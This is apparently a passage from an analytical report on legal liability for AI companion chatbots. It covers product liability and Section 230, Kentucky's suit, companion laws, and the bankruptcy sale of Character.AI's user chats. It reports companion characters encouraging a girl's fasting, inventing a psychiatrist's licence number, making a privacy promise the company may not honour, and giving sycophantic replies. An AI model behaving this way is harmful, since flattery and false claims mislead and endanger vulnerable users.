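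Leah's persistence doesn't make the platform any less responsible for its failure, because moral responsibility isn't a fixed total to be divided between them. A court that awards damages must still decide who pays, and in the United States that depends on unsettled questions.

### Is a companion's reply a product or speech?

If a companion is a product, its maker can be liable for injuries caused by a defective design, sometimes even if the maker took reasonable care. If the companion's replies are speech, the First Amendment to the US Constitution may protect them. American courts have generally refused to make publishers pay when someone reads a book or plays a game and then hurts themselves.

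The best-known ruling on this comes from Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death. Character.AI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing in part that its users had a right to receive the characters' speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She declined, at that stage, to hold that the model's output was speech. She allowed product liability claims to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

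Under that approach, a useless age check is a design fault but a tragic plot is not. Marek is harder to classify. His jealousy is an idea in a story, but when he stays in character while a girl describes starving herself, that looks more like a design fault, because the platform could make an exception for emergencies without changing the rest of the story.

No higher court tested this reasoning, and other courts are free to disagree with it. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Character.AI settled several suits about self-harm and suicide earlier in 2026 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Garcia's case ended in a settlement and dismissal in October (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The settlement left open whether the company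 was at fault and whether a character contributed to the death.

The European Union has partly answered this question in its new Product Liability Directive, which counts software, including AI, as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. The directive applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, so courts will need years to work out what counts as a defective companion.

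### Is a platform protected when users write the characters?

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". This is why people who are defamed on a social network usually can't sue the network. A character platform could argue that its characters are also content provided by users.

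The argument is much stronger for a character's definition than for its replies. In Pennsylvania's case, the user who made Emilie, the false psychiatrist, presumably wrote the words "Doctor of psychiatry" in her listing, but the model, not a user, produced the false licence number. Section 230 also treats anyone who helps to develop content, even in part, as a provider of that content, which makes it harder for a company to deny responsibility for a sentence its model wrote.

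A character's definition can almost completely determine a reply. If an author writes that a character always greets people with a particular insult, the model adds very little by repeating it. A court might therefore shield the platform from liability for that greeting but not for what the character says an hour later. The platform's recommendations are a separate issue because the platform decides which characters to promote.

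### Does a user's own steering reduce the company's liability?

In many US states, a court reduces damages by the injured person's share of the fault. A company could therefore argue that Leah brought the harm on herself by regenerating. OpenAI made a similar argument in November 2025, when it answered the suit over Adam Raine's death by pointing to his "misuse" of ChatGPT.

Such an argument should depend on what the user did. If Leah had typed the praise for fasting into Marek's reply herself, the company could reasonably say that its model never produced it. Regenerating is different because the model wrote all six versions and the platform invited her to ask for more. Writing a character definition lies in between. The user may have asked for the harmful behavior directly, by writing "praise me when I skip meals," or may have asked only for a strict trainer and got one who encourages starvation.

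This defence has two general limits. Manufacturers usually have to allow for misuse they can foresee, and a company that sells unlimited swipes should expect people to use them to find the reply they want. Courts also hold children to a lower standard of care than adults. The defence would therefore be weak against Leah and stronger against an adult who had bypassed several warnings.

Under the EU directive, a court can reduce a company's liability because the injured person, here the user, was partly at fault, but not because a third party, such as Marek's author, also contributed to the harm. The company may be able to recover some of the money from the author, but it is unlikely to find him.

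Any such defence also depends on whether the company has kept the discarded replies.

### Kentucky's suit

Kentucky's case against Character.AI avoids some of these difficulties. The state's attorney general sued the company and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, in state court in January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) lists five counts. The first alleges that the company deceived consumers by marketing the app as safe for young people and used their data to fine-tune its model without consent. The others concern children's data, other state laws, the state constitution and unjust enrichment.

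A deceptive marketing claim concerns what the company told the public, so the state doesn't have to prove that a chat injured a particular child. Who wrote the characters also matters less. Kentucky complains about chatbots based on *Paw Patrol* and *Sesame Street* and about others that called themselves therapists. Users probably made many of these, but the state treats them as part of what the company was offering to children.

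Kentucky is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation, the company's profits from the alleged practices and a permanent ban on them in the state. As of December 7, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the allegations and no answer from the company. Bankruptcy normally pauses private suits against a company but not a state's enforcement of its consumer laws, though the state may have trouble collecting any penalty. Kentucky also named the founders, which matters more because they are not the bankrupt party.

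Other states may bring lawsuits like Kentucky's. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* mentions a December 2025 letter in which 42 attorneys general demanded that AI companies act against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". If courts accept that excessive agreement can break consumer law, companies would be responsible for how their models respond to users' steering as well as for banned content.

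### What do companion laws require?

Companion laws are meant to prevent the harm that lawsuits address only afterward. The table describes each rule as adopted, except China's, which is the regulator's December 2025 proposal. Later amendments may have changed the details.

| Place and rule | What it requires | Does it address user-made characters or settings? |
|---|---|---|
| California: SB 243, in force from January 1, 2026 | Disclosure that a companion is AI if a reasonable person could be misled; a published protocol on suicide and self-harm; for known minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit images | No; the duties fall on whoever operates the platform |
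| New York: companion law, in force from November 5, 2025 | A protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services; regular reminders that the companion is not human | Only in its definition of a companion, which includes remembering a user's preferences |
| EU: AI Act, in stages from February 2025 | No manipulation or exploitation of vulnerable people that causes significant harm; from August 2026, disclosure that the user is talking to AI | No |
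| UK: Online Safety Act 2023 | Services that carry users' content must reduce the risks from illegal material and protect children | Yes; the regulator, Ofcom, counts characters that users make and share as user content |
| Australia: online safety codes, in force for companions from March 2026 | Protection of children from sexually explicit and self-harm content, including age checks | Not separately; the concern is what the companion can produce |
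| China: draft rules of December 2025 | A reminder after two hours of continuous use; a human takes over if a user threatens suicide; separate consent before training on chats | Partly; users could delete their chat histories |

Britain's approach is the most relevant to published characters. Ofcom set it out in November 2024, after users had made chatbots that imitated dead children. But the approach depends on users sharing their characters, so the Act might not cover a companion that only its user can talk to. The British government announced in February 2026 that it would close this gap for chatbots.

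The American laws would have done little for Leah. She claimed to be an adult, so California's extra protections for known minors might never have applied to her. California and New York both require a protocol on suicide and self-harm, but a platform could argue that skipping a meal is neither. New York's reminders apply to adults too, so Marek would have told her regularly that he wasn't human, which she already knew.

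The laws also differ in who can enforce them. Californians who suffer an injury from a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas in New York the attorney general enforces the law. A private right to sue gives companies a stronger reason to comply, but it may also encourage them to restrict harmless characters.

None of these laws specifies what should happen to a companion when its platform closes or changes owners. European data protection law comes closest, since it gives people the right to a copy of the personal data they have provided. That right should cover much of what a user typed, but it is less clear whether it covers the companion's replies.

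### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI put that question before an American court when it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a business keep operating while a court supervises its debts or its sale. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

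Character.AI's assets included conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the proposed sale also covered location-related data and the risk scores the company had given to flagged users. Such records can help a platform protect someone like Leah, but they can also be sold in a bankruptcy.

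Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general set out nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's template sale contract contained none of them. The judge, Brendan Shannon, indicated that he would overrule objections to the auction rules. In November, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition made an opening bid of $10 million, one day after it was incorporated. Harrison Dupré reports that the judge accepted this as a starting point only on condition that Character.AI name the bidder's backer, which turned out to be the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

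The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on November 16 required a court order that would transfer the chats without asking users for consent again and free the buyer from liability for users' interactions before the sale. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Character.AI's promises in the contract about privacy, age checks and minors would lapse when the sale closed, and that the buyer made no commitments about what would happen afterwards. On these terms, the buyer would get the characters, but people whom those characters had already harmed could claim only against what was left of the old company, or perhaps its founders.

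Without such a clause, few investors would buy a platform, because they would take on unlimited liability for millions of old conversations. If nobody buys it, users lose their companions and the platform's creditors get less. But the clause also makes it easier for a business to profit from risky companions without paying for the harm they cause, so a court should at least make sure that enough of the sale price is available to injured users.

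### What did the company promise?

A coalition of attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. They argued that state law prohibits selling users' personal information, especially sensitive chats and chats that users wrote as minors. They also wrote that nobody could take over the platform without "the safeguards that state consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws require", as Hong quotes them.

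The states say Character.AI promised its users that it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, found the privacy policy "ambiguous" and thought it suggested that the company could sell at least some chats. But when someone asked the chatbot whether it would share their conversations, it answered, "Not without your explicit permission" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*).

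As with Emilie's licence number, the model may only have been continuing a scene. But only the company could make this answer true, so it should either keep such promises or stop its model from making them.

In November the US Trustee appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, to examine the sale, according to the filings that Jones lists. She can advise the judge on these questions but can't block the sale.

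### The auction result

On December 2 the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform, including the brand, the apps and the AI models, with a bid of over $32 million, of which $24.7 million was cash. Disney won a separate $20 million licence to the company's training and safety code, but not to its user data or finished models, according to Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*. Disney has said it will hire most of the staff, so Smirks and Pangs may have to run the characters without many of the people who built their safeguards.

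The court had not approved either deal by December 6, when Faisal reported that a hearing was due on December 7 and 8. If the judge approves them, the company expects to complete both around the end of the month.

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says chats will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and histories. This is a fair point, because if the court excluded every sensitive conversation, as some privacy advocates might prefer, many adults would lose their companions' memory of them.

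The company also promises not to transfer under-18 users' accounts or associated data to the buyer. This is a real concession to the states, but it has gaps. Leah registered as an adult, so her chats will probably be transferred unless the company has worked out her age. Chats that someone wrote at 16 might also be transferred if that person is now 18, although the states wanted to protect those too. Teenagers whose accounts aren't transferred may lose characters they spent months writing, and the announcement doesn't mention whether they can save them first.

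### Who controls what users made?

Users of Character.AI wrote the characters and their side of every conversation, but had no vote on who should run the characters next. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, warned that the terms of the November bid would not require the buyer to honour requests to delete data. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*, described bankruptcy as a "get out of all your privacy obligations free" situation. Whether she is right depends largely on what the judge writes into the sale order.

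The controls that let users shape a companion gave them no say in its sale. A user can edit Oskar's jokes every day, but the edits don't affect who stores what he says. Users could reasonably ask for further rights, such as notice before a sale, a way to export a character with its chats, and deletion that binds the next owner. With these rights, someone could refuse the new owner without abandoning the companion.

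Jones points out that a model can retain traces of users' chats even after the company deletes them. Character.AI states in its own documentation that it trains its models on users' interactions, and Kentucky alleges that these included minors' emotional disclosures. The attorneys general have therefore asked the court to keep models trained on certain sensitive data out of the sale. They cite cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission ordered companies to destroy models built on improperly obtained data, including one that used children's data from a weight-loss app.

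Destroying a model would be a much more drastic step here than in those cases. Every character on the platform runs on the company's models, so the companions of adults who had done nothing wrong could change overnight. That harm might be justified if the company did use children's conversations unlawfully. The company told its proposed buyer that it has records showing where most of the training data came from, and the court should have someone examine those records before it decides.
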